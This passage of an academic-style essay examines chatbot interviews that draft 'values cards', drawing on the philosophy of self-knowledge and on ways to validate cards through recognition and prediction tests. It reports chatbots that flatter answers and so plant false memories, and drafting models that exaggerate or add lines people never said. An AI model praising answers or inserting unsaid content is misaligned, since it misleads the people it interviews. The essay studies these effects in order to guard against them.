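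People can also reject what a model offers. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the people who wrote with a model accepted none of its suggestions, and people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer than people who agreed. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants turned down a suggestion because "that was not the thing I experienced". The participant could reject it because it described a particular experience. A draft for Judith should therefore be specific enough for her to tell if it is wrong. For example, she could reject "I check which way the bedroom faces" more easily than "I care about feeling at home", which nobody would object to.

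### Safeguards and how well they work

The simplest safeguard is to ask Judith for her own statement before she sees the draft, so that the researcher can see what changed. This won't stop the draft from influencing her. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had collected people's opinions weeks earlier, and those opinions still shifted. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a program's answer. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the program disagreed. Asking first may also make Judith feel committed to the view she states, which is why Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask for opinions before their task.

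The model should then ask open questions. Chan and colleagues' misleading form doubled the number of false memories, so the questions should leave out anything the person hasn't mentioned. It should also not confirm or praise answers, since the chatbot that did so led to the most false memories of the four conditions. The model can acknowledge an answer by repeating a few of the person's words and asking what happened next.

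The evidence for staying close to the person's words is more direct. Readers' ratings of the writer moved by an average of 10.5 points when Röttger and colleagues' models had only a number to work from, and by 10.2 when they had the person's bullet points. The ratings moved by only 4.8 points when the model had the full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it. Notes are therefore a poor substitute for the transcript. Even with the transcript, an instruction to be faithful isn't enough. When Röttger and colleagues told a model to preserve the writer's position, it made people look about as extreme as it had without that instruction. It is safer to have ordinary software check that every quotation on the card appears word for word in the interview.

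Quotations can still mislead if the person was only repeating the chatbot, so each line of the value statement needs a source and a note of who raised the idea first. Klingefjord and colleagues say that each winning value in their study can be traced to an individual's input. This is useful, but it leads to a person's interview, not to the sentence that supports a particular line. An invented example for Judith shows the difference.

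| Line in the draft | Judith's closest words | Who raised it first | What the interviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rooms where I can read without a lamp" | "I thought, I could read in here without a lamp" | Judith | Keeps it |
| "Mornings when the sun reaches the table" | "Yes, mornings are lovely" | The chatbot | Asks about the last viewing without mentioning mornings |
| "Corners where a visitor would want to sit and read" | None | The drafting model | Deletes it, or marks it as the model's suggestion |

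The evidence for tracing lines is indirect. Tracing would have caught the loyalty and blessing on the published card, but it can't catch a false line that Judith raised herself.

Showing Judith two contrasting drafts deals with acquiescence, because she can't just say yes. One might say that she chooses homes by their light, and the other that she chooses by rent and is pleased when the flat turns out to be bright. The drafts should be equally well written, because Röttger and colleagues' participants also compared two texts, and many may have preferred the model's for its polish. Judith also needs to be able to answer "neither", or she may pick the more flattering of two wrong accounts. Using two drafts is a safeguard based on reasoning about how people answer questions, and it would be easy to test by giving some people one draft and others two.

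General warnings seem to do little. Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported one failure, and Röttger and colleagues showed 669 new writers notices such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited no more often than those who saw no notice, and preferred the model's text just as much. Telling people what a particular model favours may work better. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers relied less on a model when they were shown the values it had been given, in some cases beside their own. But relying less on a model doesn't guarantee a more accurate text.

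Choosing a drafting model by how much people like its drafts can favor a less faithful one. In a further study, Röttger and colleagues had software generate several paragraphs and select the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the model's text to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Judith may still want to keep the line about corners after learning that it came from the model. The interviewer can let her, provided they record that the model proposed it and when she accepted it. Otherwise someone who reads the card next year will take the line as evidence of what she looked for when she chose this flat.

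## Whether a report that is wrong about the past can still state a value

The model's line about corners where a visitor could read may describe something that played no part in Judith's choice of flat. If she keeps the line, some philosophers would still accept it as a statement of what she values, because they think a person who says what she cares about is making up her mind rather than reporting on it. Others think she is interpreting herself much as a stranger would, and may be wrong.

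Suppose a chatbot interviews a father, Martin, about his values, and he picks the question about homework. He says that when he and his ten-year-old son, Theo, argue over homework, he attends to Theo's curiosity, such as what Theo asks about and when he loses interest. The chatbot drafts a card listing these things, and Martin sincerely approves it. But Martin works late and has most of these arguments by text message. In his last 40 messages about homework, he asks about marks in 34 and about what Theo found interesting in one. After the interview, he tries to live by the card.

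### Making up one's mind

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a feeling she already has. She answers a deliberative question, such as what she thinks her chances are of arriving on time, by making up her mind, and to do so she considers the traffic and the distance, not evidence about herself. Moran calls the question about her belief "transparent" to the question about the world, and calls an answer reached this way an avowal.

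This would explain why people can often say what they believe without observing themselves, and why others usually take their word for it. Someone who states a belief has just decided what to believe, which is up to her, so she doesn't need to be especially good at observing her own mind.

Martin may have answered the chatbot by thinking about Theo and concluding that a ten-year-old's curiosity matters more than his marks. The 34 messages can't refute a conclusion he has only now reached.

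But Moran accepts that people sometimes have to answer questions about themselves from evidence. Martin has to answer "What did you attend to last Tuesday?" this way, because he can't settle it by considering what deserves attention. Moran also describes a form of bad faith in which a person shifts between the two kinds of question to avoid the demands of either. Martin does this if Theo complains that his father only ever asks about marks and Martin replies that curiosity is what matters to him.

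The account also fits beliefs better than attention. Once Martin concludes that curiosity matters, he believes it. But noticing a tired child's curiosity at 8:30 p.m. is a habit, and he doesn't acquire it by concluding that he should have it.

### Living up to a description

McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, agrees with Moran that people can speak for their own minds because they shape those minds, but she thinks reaching a conclusion is often only the start of that shaping. On her view, believing or wanting something means having a complex set of dispositions to think, speak, feel and act. A beginner pilot may know she should trust her instruments and still find it hard, under stress, to resist her bodily sensations. A warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot helps.

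In McGeer's account, people who describe themselves take on a responsibility to match the description, because others rely on it. When someone's actions don't match her words, she can change what she does, or she can retract, explain or apologise. People also use these descriptions as resolutions and reminders. The philosopher David Velleman has similarly argued that people tend to act in ways that fit the stories they tell about themselves, so telling a story can help to make it true.

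McGeer and Moran disagree about how much help a person may use. According to McGeer, Moran thinks someone who produces a desire in himself by training, or with the cooperation of friends, remains passive towards it, as if he had inflicted it on himself. She answers with Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Farebrother has promised to support Fred Vincy's hopes of marrying Mary Garth, whom he loves himself. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He tells Fred so, because he thinks confessing the temptation is the surest way to resist it. McGeer sees this as a moral achievement, not as a sign that Farebrother's loyalty isn't really his own.

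Martin could do something similar by asking his son Theo to reply "volcanoes" whenever Martin's first question is about marks. If this works, it would be odd to say that the value isn't Martin's because he needed Theo's help.

McGeer's version of the argument is more convincing than Moran's for values cards, partly because Martin can fail to meet its requirements. If he is still asking about marks after six months, and has neither apologised nor withdrawn the card, he has lost his claim to speak for himself on this subject. Her version also does not make the card true of last year. If Martin told Theo that he had always cared most about Theo's curiosity, he owes him a retraction.

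### Benefits of a mistaken explanation

Bortolotti defends people like Martin without requiring them to change. In her example, Roberto picks the rightmost pair of Nisbett and Wilson's identical stockings because of its position, and comes up with brightness as his reason only when someone asks why he chose it. He confabulates, but he knows which pair he chose and sincerely endorses the choice. Bortolotti concludes that his ignorance of what caused the choice doesn't undermine his knowledge of his own attitudes.

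Bortolotti thinks the sense of competence and coherence that people get from confabulating can help them in practice. Giving a reason also lets other people question it. She cites research finding that graduates who played down how much their preferences varied were more likely to feel good about their job search and to get desirable offers. Someone who says she chose for a good reason may also be more likely to choose for good reasons later.

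Most of this evidence is about people who think well of themselves or see their preferences as consistent, not about people who have given a false reason. Giving a false reason may also harm someone else, even if it benefits the person who gives it. Bortolotti describes a biased company director who hires Tim over Arya and says that he was more confident and experienced, but Arya was his equal in both. The director then believes that she values experience. She may also believe that Arya lacks it, and Bortolotti counts such further false beliefs as a drawback of confabulation. Similarly, Martin's card could persuade him that Theo's complaint is unfair.

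Theo, at least, would challenge Martin. A chatbot that accepts Martin's answer and thanks him gives him little of the feedback that Bortolotti counts among the benefits.

Her defence of self-knowledge also sets too low a standard for this purpose. She thinks it is too demanding to require that people's accounts of themselves predict their behaviour, and she is probably right about choosing stockings. But a card is a statement about a whole kind of choice. If Martin's card describes neither his past arguments with Theo nor his future ones, it hardly matters that he knows he approved it.

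### Interpreting oneself as a stranger would

Peter Carruthers holds that people have no special way of knowing their own thoughts, and that they attribute thoughts to themselves as they do to others, by interpreting evidence. Some philosophers accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, and so sometimes confabulate, but maintain that at other times people know their own thoughts directly. An essay published by the National Humanities Center (2011) in defence of Carruthers's view objects that these philosophers need a principled account of when people interpret themselves and when they know directly. Morris and colleagues' research offers the beginnings of one, since people described how they weighted attributes fairly well when they had just made the choices and had a list of the attributes in front of them. But someone who was only interpreting good evidence would also do well under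 those conditions.

On Carruthers' view, Martin heard himself think "his curiosity matters more" and took this as a sign of what he values, much as Theo's teacher might if she read the card. Martin had 40 messages, which were better evidence than the teacher had, but he didn't use them.

This view also threatens the commitment argument. If Martin has to interpret himself, he can be wrong about whether he has resolved anything or just liked the sound of a sentence. The objection is strongest against an account like Moran's, in which a person is supposed to get his attitude by settling the question. It is weaker against McGeer's, because other people can hold Martin to what he told them, whatever was going on in his mind. For example, a man who promises to help a friend move house has still made a promise, even if he didn't quite mean it.

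Scaife argues, in Bortolotti's summary, that we should doubt that self-knowledge is reliable, because people confabulate often and their confabulated explanations are virtually indistinguishable from well-founded ones. Carruthers also claims that the two are indistinguishable. Fiala and Nichols (2009) disagree, saying that people typically have little confidence in what they confabulate. The experiments with swapped photographs count against this view, because people sounded just as confident after a swap as they did when explaining their real choices, although some may have confabulated about those choices too.

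Scaife's argument is most worrying when a person's word is the only evidence. Martin's account can be checked against the messages on his phone and against Theo's opinion. But in a values interview, the chatbot usually has only the person's word, and people seldom keep a record like Martin's of how they chose.

*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* proposes that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to know the reasons for their own attitudes, which would explain why Martin answered at all. A father probably feels that obligation strongly when asked about his son, and a chatbot that keeps asking what underlies his opinion will make him feel it more.

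### What the two sides conclude about Martin

Those who treat the card as a commitment would say it states a value Martin holds from the day he adopts it, provided he tries to live by it. His messages show where he is likely to slip, and he can treat each slip as a failure to keep that commitment. The sceptics would say he was wrong about himself and might just as easily have approved a card about perseverance. If he later becomes the father the card describes, they would say that the description came true, not that he knew himself when he gave it.

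Both sides can accept that Martin did not attend to curiosity last year. They disagree about how much the mistake matters, which depends on what the card is for. It does little harm if Martin keeps the card on the fridge to remind himself how he wants to treat his son, as long as he doesn't use it to deny what he did. But the card is useless to a developer who wants to teach a language model what guides parents through arguments about homework, because marks guided Martin in his.

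Martin's messages may even be a better guide to what he values than his card. Suppose he left school at 16 without qualifications and has regretted it ever since. He may ask about marks because he cares, with good reason, about what Theo will be able to do at 20. McGeer discusses people who suppress sound misgivings in order to stick to a bad judgment, and she warns that persistent reluctance may be a sign of something a person should consider. If Martin finds it hard to stop asking about marks, he may have a bad habit, or he may have left something he values out of the card.

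### A commitment that nobody has tried out

People can commit themselves to words they didn't write. A couple who repeat a standard wedding vow bind themselves as firmly as a couple who wrote their own. So the commitment reading can still be right even though the chatbot suggested "curiosity", as long as Martin understood the word and could have refused it. But his commitment wouldn't show that he knows how to act on it, just as a vow doesn't show that a couple know how to stay married.

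Klingefjord and colleagues claim that people learn what to attend to by acting on a value. If so, a card might record something a person has learned from experience. Minutes after the interview, Martin's card doesn't, because he hasn't yet found out what to do when Theo is curious about everything except fractions, or when the test is tomorrow. After a year he might know, and he might also have rewritten the card. So anyone who defends his card as a commitment has to give up the claim that it records tested wisdom, at least until he has lived by it.

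Sincere reasoning cannot replace the missing experience either. McGeer contrasts Farebrother with Bulstrode, a banker in the same novel who sincerely judges everything he does by whether it serves God's cause. He acts on his conclusions without hesitation, and they always permit what he wanted. He cheats people and eventually lets a sick enemy die. McGeer argues that someone like Bulstrode deceives himself because he never looks at himself as he looks at others. Martin's case is far milder, but he too could go on caring about marks while telling himself that he praises Theo's questions for their own sake.

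Farebrother, by contrast, could keep his promise because he knew what would tempt him to break it. Martin needs the same kind of knowledge, so an accurate account of the past matters even to someone who sees the card only as a commitment. If Martin believes he has always attended to Theo's curiosity, he has no reason to ask his son for help.

Even if Martin changes, his later conduct won't show that his original answer was right. He may have changed because of the card, just as some people's preferences shift after researchers hand them a swapped answer. The change could still be good for Theo, and it could make the value truly Martin's. But if thousands of parents accepted the same suggestion from the same chatbot and began to live by it, their agreement would be poor evidence that they had each independently found it wise.

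An interviewer can avoid much of this trouble by letting Martin write both his past habit and his current aim on the card, with a date: "I have mostly asked Theo about his marks. Since 3 March I have been trying to notice what he is curious about." Martin can still say everything he could honestly claim, and a reader in September will know to ask him how it went.

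## Testing a value statement by recognition and later choices

Theo can compare Martin's card with 40 text messages, but researchers who collect cards from hundreds of people rarely have such records, so they usually ask each person whether the card is right. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 95% felt well represented by their card after the software had merged similar ones.

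Some of these participants approved a card drafted from someone else's interview and had little to compare it with. This isn't a problem if the two people share the value, but a participant's approval is evidence that they share it only if she would have rejected a card that didn't fit her.

### How much a "yes" tells

To find out whether people turn down cards that don't fit them, a researcher needs to include foils, which are statements that are not the person's own. Suppose a researcher gives 100 tenants the card from their own interview and another 100 tenants a stranger's card, without telling anyone which kind they have. Of the tenants with their own card, 95 say it expresses what they care about. How strongly those answers support the cards' accuracy depends on how many tenants with a stranger's card say the same.

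| Tenants who accept a stranger's card | Chance that an accepted card is the tenant's own |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 95 / 185 = 51% |
| 50 of 100 | 95 / 145 = 66% |
| 20 of 100 | 95 / 115 = 83% |

In the top row, a researcher who knows that a tenant said yes can do little better than chance at guessing whose card it was. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't try foils of this kind, so their 95% could belong in any row. The top row is quite plausible, since few parents would reject a card about noticing what makes a child curious, and Forer's students mostly accepted the same description he had given to the whole class.

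One step in the trial came close to using foils, though it asked participants which cards would be wise to apply, not which card was theirs. They chose from cards that other people had written for the question they had picked, mixed with cards from the other two questions. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are so general that they seem wise almost anywhere. Still, participants passed over more than 60% of the cards, so people don't approve of everything when they can choose.

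Klingefjord and colleagues also showed each participant their own value between one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. Of the participants, 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers describe what seems to be the same result as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. If that description is right, people readily prefer a card that came from someone else's interview, and we can learn little from their approval about whose values a card describes. But participants may only have accepted the result of the vote, without preferring the winning value to their own.

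### Picking one's own statement out of several

In a recognition test, the person has to find her own statement among several others, so she can't pass just by agreeing with what she is shown. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested students this way in 1989 and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). The students judged a series of invented cases, and the researchers fitted weights to each student's judgments. Each student then tried to pick out her own weights from an array of possible sets.

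According to Newell and Shanks, students did far better on this test than earlier research had suggested they would, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet the same students seemed to have only poor to moderate insight when the researchers compared their stated weights with their fitted ones. They may have been able to recognise a description they couldn't have written themselves. Remembering the numbers they had given, such as 2.5 for one attribute, also helped some students pick out their own stated weights.

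Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, made it harder to rely on memory. Family doctors in Britain had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering drugs, to 130 invented patients, each described by 13 facts. They had also rated how important each fact was. Ten months later, 32 of the doctors looked at 12 bar charts of the weights fitted to doctors' decisions, one their own and the rest their colleagues', and chose the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. They then did the same with charts of the importance ratings.

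With three picks, a doctor who guessed would include his own chart 25% of the time. The doctors did so 48% of the time with the fitted weights and 50% with their own ratings. They could hardly have remembered exact numbers after ten months, so they must have known something about how they prescribed, though about half still missed their own chart.

In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 doctors chose to see while they were deciding. What the doctors looked up resembled their ratings of what had influenced them, but not their fitted weights. The researchers suggest that doctors know how much they attend to each piece of information, which is different from knowing how much it affects their decisions. If so, Judith could recognise an accurate list of what she looks at in a flat without knowing which items decide where she lives. Balcombe and colleagues' food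 study gives reason for caution, because the students' reports had little to do with where they had looked.

### Recognition tests for values cards

To adapt the method, a researcher could show Judith her own card and five from other tenants. All six people should have answered the same question, or Judith will pick the only card about flats. The same model should draft all the cards, at the same length. The other five cards should differ from hers in substance, because nobody can be expected to tell her own card from one with the same meaning. Judith should also have the option to say that none of the six is hers.

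She shouldn't see her card beforehand, or she could pick it out just by remembering its wording. Even if she hasn't, she may remember the interview and look for the card that mentions her basement. Waiting a few weeks helps, and the researcher can have the model reword all six cards and leave out such details.

Passing this test wouldn't show that every line on the card is true. The woman who received the "Religious Adherence" card would have found it easily among five cards about autonomy or empathy, even though GPT-4 had added loyalty and blessing to it. A researcher can catch such additions by mixing the card's four items with four that the model invents for a person of the same age, faith and opinions, and asking the woman which ones apply. If she accepts the invented items as often as the ones on her card, the card adds nothing to what the model would have guessed about a person like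 her.

### Predicting choices from a statement

In both kinds of recognition test, the researcher still relies on the person's word. A prediction test instead compares Judith's card with her choices. Judith first chooses between pairs of flats, and the researcher hides her choices from the interviewer and from the model that drafts the card. A reader who has never met her, either a person or another model, then uses the card to predict her choice in each pair.

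The share of correct predictions means little without comparisons. The same reader should also predict Judith's choices from a stranger's card, because anyone can guess that most tenants avoid a flat above a nightclub. The reader should then predict them from only her age, income and household. Judith should also make the same choices again two weeks later, because we can't expect a reader to predict her perfectly if she isn't consistent herself.

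The card has to be relevant to the choices. Judith's card leaves out her budget, so if rent decides most of her choices, a reader who has only the card will predict them badly even when every line on it is true. The researcher can avoid this by pairing flats with similar rents, as long as she also finds out how often rent overrides everything else.

It is also better to use flats like those on the market. Newell and Shanks repeat an example from Harries and colleagues about a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because patients with one often have the other. If researchers invent patients who have only one of them, the doctor may rely on whichever he notices, and the fitted model will then give each sign a moderate weight although he rates both as very important. Judith may similarly treat a high floor as a sign of a bright flat. Reilly and Doherty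 found that stated and fitted weights matched better when the invented cases kept the real-life links between attributes. Realistic flats make it harder to separate the effects of light and height, but a researcher testing a whole card doesn't need to separate them.

Statements often predict less well than past behaviour. In both of Reilly and Doherty's studies, fitted weights predicted a set of held-back judgments better than stated weights did for almost every student. But Newell and Shanks report that in 2000, Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to find out how 19 flight instructors made their judgments, and that the instructors' own accounts predicted better than fitted weights for 12 of them. This result is encouraging but not firm, because if the two methods were equally good, the interviews would still win for 12 or more of the 19 about 18% of the time. Flight instructors, unlike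 tenants, also work with explicit standards. Cash and Oppenheimer's home study, in which stated weights predicted later choices nearly as well as fitted weights, falls between these results.

### What a two-hour interview can predict

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of interviews as a basis for prediction. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers gave a language model the full transcript of each person's interview and told it to answer as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

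The model gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. The participants took the survey again after two weeks and matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's consistency, and the average was 0.85. They did the same calculation for models that had less information.

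| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|
| The whole interview | 0.85 |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 0.83 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 0.79 |
| Answers to other survey questions and economic games (100 people only) | 0.76 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.70 |

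The model scored 0.71 with four demographic facts alone, and the interview closed about half of the remaining distance to 1.

The bottom row is the most relevant to values cards because the paragraph, like a card, was a short description that the person endorsed, in this case by writing it. It predicted survey answers no better than demographics did, but it did help predict personality scores. Brevity alone can't explain the weak survey result, since the summary did nearly as well as the full transcript. The summary kept facts from two hours of what people said, while the paragraph included only what they thought worth mentioning about themselves, and a values card is even more selective.

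These results also don't show that people know why they think or choose as they do. A model might infer Judith's opinion on rent control from her account of growing up in a basement, even if she doesn't know the two are connected. The model mostly predicts another report by the same person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, calls the result the strongest evidence of its kind, but classes it as a match between recorded answers. Park and colleagues didn't follow people over the long term or ask anyone close to a participant to judge the copy.

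The study came closest to real choices with five economic games played for money, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interview-based model's predictions correlated 0.66 with what people did, but its average error was not significantly different from that of the models that had only demographics or the self-written paragraph. The two-hour interviews improved predictions of survey answers but did not detectably improve predictions of play in the games. The games may have been too unlike anything discussed in the interviews. A values interview should do better if it asks about the same kind of choice that the researcher then predicts.

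Nobody seems to have tested values cards themselves in either way. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't hold back any choices in their trial.

### An invented study of 200 tenants

Suppose a researcher has 200 tenants each make 20 choices between two flats at similar rents, and keeps the answers to herself. A chatbot then interviews each tenant about choosing a home, and a model drafts a card. Two weeks later, each tenant tries to pick out their own card from six and makes the same 20 choices again.

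Exactly 100 tenants find their own card. If everyone had guessed, about 33 would have. To estimate how many really recognised their card, the researcher can assume that a share k of the tenants knew it and that the rest picked at random:

share who are right = k + (1 − k) / 6

With half of the tenants right, k is 0.4, so about 80 tenants recognised their card and 20 of the other 120 guessed correctly. This is a simplification, since some tenants may have ruled out four cards and guessed between the last two, but it shows that a result of 50% doesn't mean half the tenants knew their card.

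For each tenant, the researcher also tells an outsider the tenant's age, job and household, and asks which of the six cards is the tenant's. The outsiders are right for 60 tenants, which by the same formula means that they could tell for about 32 and guessed the other 28 correctly by luck. For example, the card about silence probably doesn't belong to a parent of toddlers. Tenants still do clearly better than outsiders, so the cards must contain something about the tenants that their circumstances don't reveal.

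The readers' predictions of the first 20 choices come out as follows.

| Basis for the prediction | Average number right out of 20 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 10 | 50% |
| A stranger's card | 12 | 60% |
| Age, income and household | 12.4 | 62% |
| The tenant's own card | 13.6 | 68% |
| The tenant's own choices two weeks later | 16 | 80% |

A tenant's own card predicts 68% of their choices and a stranger's card predicts 60%, so only 8 points, or 1.6 choices in 20, come from information specific to the tenant. If this difference varies between tenants with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for 200 tenants is 15 / √200, or about 1.1 points, so the true advantage probably lies between 6 and 10 points. This calculation uses the number of tenants rather than the 4,000 separate predictions because predictions for the same person tend to be right or wrong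 together.

She learns more from the choices for which the two cards lead to different predictions. Suppose 8 of every 20 choices are like this. One of the two cards must be right each time, so an advantage of 1.6 choices means that the tenant's own card is right in 4.8 of the 8, or 60%, and the stranger's in 3.2. A better study would include more pairs of flats for which the predictions differ, such as a bright flat on a noisy street against a dark one on a quiet street.

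Dividing by the tenants' own consistency, as Park and colleagues did, gives 68 / 80, or 0.85. That happens to equal their figure for the full interview, but a stranger's card scores 0.75 on the same measure. The card's gain over a stranger's card is more informative. It is 8 points, or 40% of the 20-point gap between a stranger's card and the tenant's own repeated choices.

A reader could score higher than 80%. Suppose Judith slightly prefers one flat in each pair and takes it 89% of the time. Her two sets of choices will then agree in 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11, or about 80%, of cases. But a reader who knew her preferences perfectly would always predict the flat she prefers and be right 89% of the time. By that standard, the card closes 8 points of a 29-point gap, or a little over a quarter. The interview between the two sets of choices may also have made some tenants' choices more consistent,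 or less. To check, the researcher would need some tenants who make both sets of choices without an interview.

The study supports the claim that the cards, on average, contain something true and particular about how these tenants choose, but it can't show whether Judith's card does. If a reader gets 14 of her 20 choices right, her card looks slightly better than average, but a card that is right 60% of the time will produce 14 or more correct answers about one time in four. Someone who wants to use Judith's card to pick a flat for her needs many more of her choices, or should ask her to look at the flat.

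### What failure would mean

Before running any test, a researcher has to decide which interpretation of the value statement to test, because a result can refute one interpretation but not another.

| Reading of the card | Suitable test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| History | Predict choices the person made before the interview | Her card does no better than a stranger's |
| Disposition | Predict choices she makes weeks or months later | The same, for the later choices |
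| Commitment | Ask her later to find the card among foils, and ask about choices that went against it | She can't find it, or doesn't mind having gone against it |

If Judith's card doesn't help predict her earlier choices, she may have misunderstood how she chose, but there are other possible explanations. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes why. Studies of self-insight reconstruct a person's way of judging twice, once from her behaviour and once from her own description, and a mismatch can come from a fault in either reconstruction. With cards, the fault can also lie with the model that drafted the text or the reader who applied it. "Corners where a visitor would want to sit and read" may accurately describe how Judith chose and still be useless to a reader who has only a floor plan.

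To narrow this down, the researcher can give Judith her card and someone else's pairs of flats, and ask which flats a person who lived by the card would take. If she and the reader disagree, the card is ambiguous. If they agree, and her own choices still don't fit the card, it is probably wrong about her. Someone close to the person can help too. If Theo had to pick out his father's card from six, he would probably choose one about marks, which would be good evidence against Martin's card as a history.

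Later choices are a fair test of disposition, but approving the card may have changed those choices. To check, the researcher can interview all the tenants and show only half of them their cards. If the cards predict later choices equally well in both groups, the tenants were probably already disposed to choose that way. If the cards predict later choices only for the tenants who saw them, seeing the card either influenced those tenants or reminded them of something they care about but tend to forget. If the cards match the later choices of the group that saw them but not the earlier choices of either group, they describe the past poorly but may be becoming true.

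A failed prediction doesn't refute a commitment, so recognition is more revealing. If Judith can't tell her card from five others a month later, it is hard to see how it could have guided her, though she may have remembered the idea and forgotten the words. The researcher can then show her three of her choices that went against the card and ask what she makes of them. On McGeer's account, someone who is committed would treat them as lapses, explain them or change the card. As foils, the researcher should also show Judith three choices that went against a stranger's card, described as if they had gone against hers, and explain the deception afterwards. If she apologises for those too, her apologies show politeness rather than commitment.
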